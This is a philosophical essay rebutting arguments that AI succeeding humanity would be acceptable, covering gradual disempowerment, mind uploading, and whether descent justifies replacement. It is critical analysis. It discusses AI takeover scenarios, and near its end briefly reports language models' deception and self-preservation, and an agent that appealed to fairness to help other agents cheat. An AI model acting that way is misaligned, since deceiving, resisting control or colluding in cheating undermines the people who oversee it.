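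One reply is that a part can have aims of its own, as a smoker's craving does. But if the smoker gives in to the craving, we say that she has lost control of herself, not that she has succeeded. So even if a rebellious AI were part of us, its success would not automatically be ours.

A successionist might give a better reply by comparing us to parents. A daughter has her own goals, and when she becomes a judge, her parents feel that her success is partly theirs. The feeling is reasonable, but it comes from loving her and having raised her. They have not merged with her, and they don't decide her cases. A successionist who makes this comparison is now arguing that AI is our child rather than that AI is us.

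Estep might say that he avoids the problem because his language models have no goals of their own. But as long as users really set the goals, AI hasn't succeeded anybody. Power may have moved from some people to others, for instance from a company's staff to its owners, which is serious but isn't succession by AI. If the models acquire goals of their own late in the process, as Estep thinks possible, the problem returns.

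The account of Kulveit and colleagues reveals a gap in the dilemma, which assumes that whatever happens must serve somebody's ends. Suppose hundreds of drivers use navigation apps to avoid a traffic jam, and the apps send them all down the same narrow street. Each app has followed its driver's instructions, but the street is blocked, which nobody wanted. Similarly, AI could be an obedient extension of every person who used it while people together lost control of their economy and governments. So even if AI systems were parts of our minds and had no goals of their own, people could still stop being the main decision-makers.

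### Surviving as a small part of something else

A successionist might accept that AI will have its own goals but reply that humans and AI will together form something larger. People would survive as a minor part of it, as mitochondria do in a cell.

Whether humans would be part of an AI future depends on what counts as being part of it. Moravec wrote that our biological heritage would not be lost because libraries, at least, would store it, but a museum that has a dodo's skeleton has not saved the dodo. In 1994 he described an even less attractive form of inclusion, in which people leave the Earth, give up their legal standing as humans and rebuild themselves as machines, competing with former companies that have done the same. A competitor that falls behind is "likely to be eaten", and the winner reorganises the loser's useful thoughts to serve other goals, which preserves those thoughts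 but not the person who had them.

He also described a more hopeful case, in which a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that does the same job. The patient compares the program's signals with the originals. The surgeon waits until she is satisfied, then switches over to the program and removes the tissue. This is repeated layer by layer until her skull is empty and her mind runs on a computer. She then speeds up her thinking 10,000 times, makes herself slower to get bored and adds memory. Her friends complain that she has become more like the machines.

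Philosophers disagree about whether such a patient would survive or be replaced by a copy. But even those who think she would survive believe this because her memories, character and attachments are still hers and still guide what she does. These might guide almost nothing if she became one millionth of a larger mind. Sutton told Patel that when an AI system absorbs knowledge from elsewhere, the new material might contain hidden goals and "could take over you". A person who joined her mind to a much larger AI system would run the same risk.

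A person can have very little influence and still exist, though, as a voter in India does with one vote among hundreds of millions. Sutton similarly says that most people have never had much say over nuclear weapons or governments but do have some control over their own lives. A person could therefore survive as a minor part of a human–AI society if she could still choose her work and friends, raise her children and refuse further changes to her mind. Many people might find that a good life. It would still be AI succession, because AI would make the larger decisions and she would keep her freedom only as long as the AI systems chose to respect it.

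### Whether descent makes replacement good

Even if AI systems are our descendants, it doesn't follow that they should replace us. Hanson's argument shows at most that natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, and what selection favours isn't necessarily what we should do. For example, selection also favours male lions that kill their rivals' cubs.

His own standards also count against replacement. In Overcoming Bias he writes that the descendants most worth indulging are, among other things, those that "least hurt other descendants". Human children are our descendants too, so AI systems that pushed them aside would do badly on this test. He also compares AI to people who leave Earth to live in space, and argues that it makes no sense to oppose one kind of descendant before it exists. But he makes an exception for those who expect their own descendants to be less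 well suited to space. Applied to AI, this exception would cover nearly everybody who has children or hopes to. One reader of the post replied that people rarely care about descendants as such, and instead care about particular people and what humans have in common.

Sutton thinks it is "our choice" whether to count AI systems as part of humanity. Patel replied that the Nazis were human, and we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Counting AI systems as part of humanity would therefore leave us with the same reasons to ask how they will behave.

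Another argument for succession compares it to each generation replacing the last. Torres traces this comparison to the suggestion that human minds are basically language models, and rejects both. The comparison also fails because parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, so children make up for a loss they don't cause. If AI displaced humanity, it would cause a loss that would not otherwise have occurred.

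A successionist could still argue that AI systems would be wiser than us or have better lives. That is a separate argument, and it would apply equally to wise and happy aliens with no connection to us. It depends on whether the systems have experiences at all and on what would happen to the people already here, and the claim that we are already cyborgs makes no difference to either question.

AI's descent from humans is more useful as evidence about what AI systems will value. Estep and Hanson are right that systems that learn from human writing will probably resemble us more than a random alien mind would. This is a reason for hope, but Estep has to count the bad traits they inherit as well as the good ones. He says the models take their values from human text, but also that their deception and self-preservation probably imitate what people do in the same text. The OpenAI agent that appealed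 to fairness in July did so to help other agents cheat.
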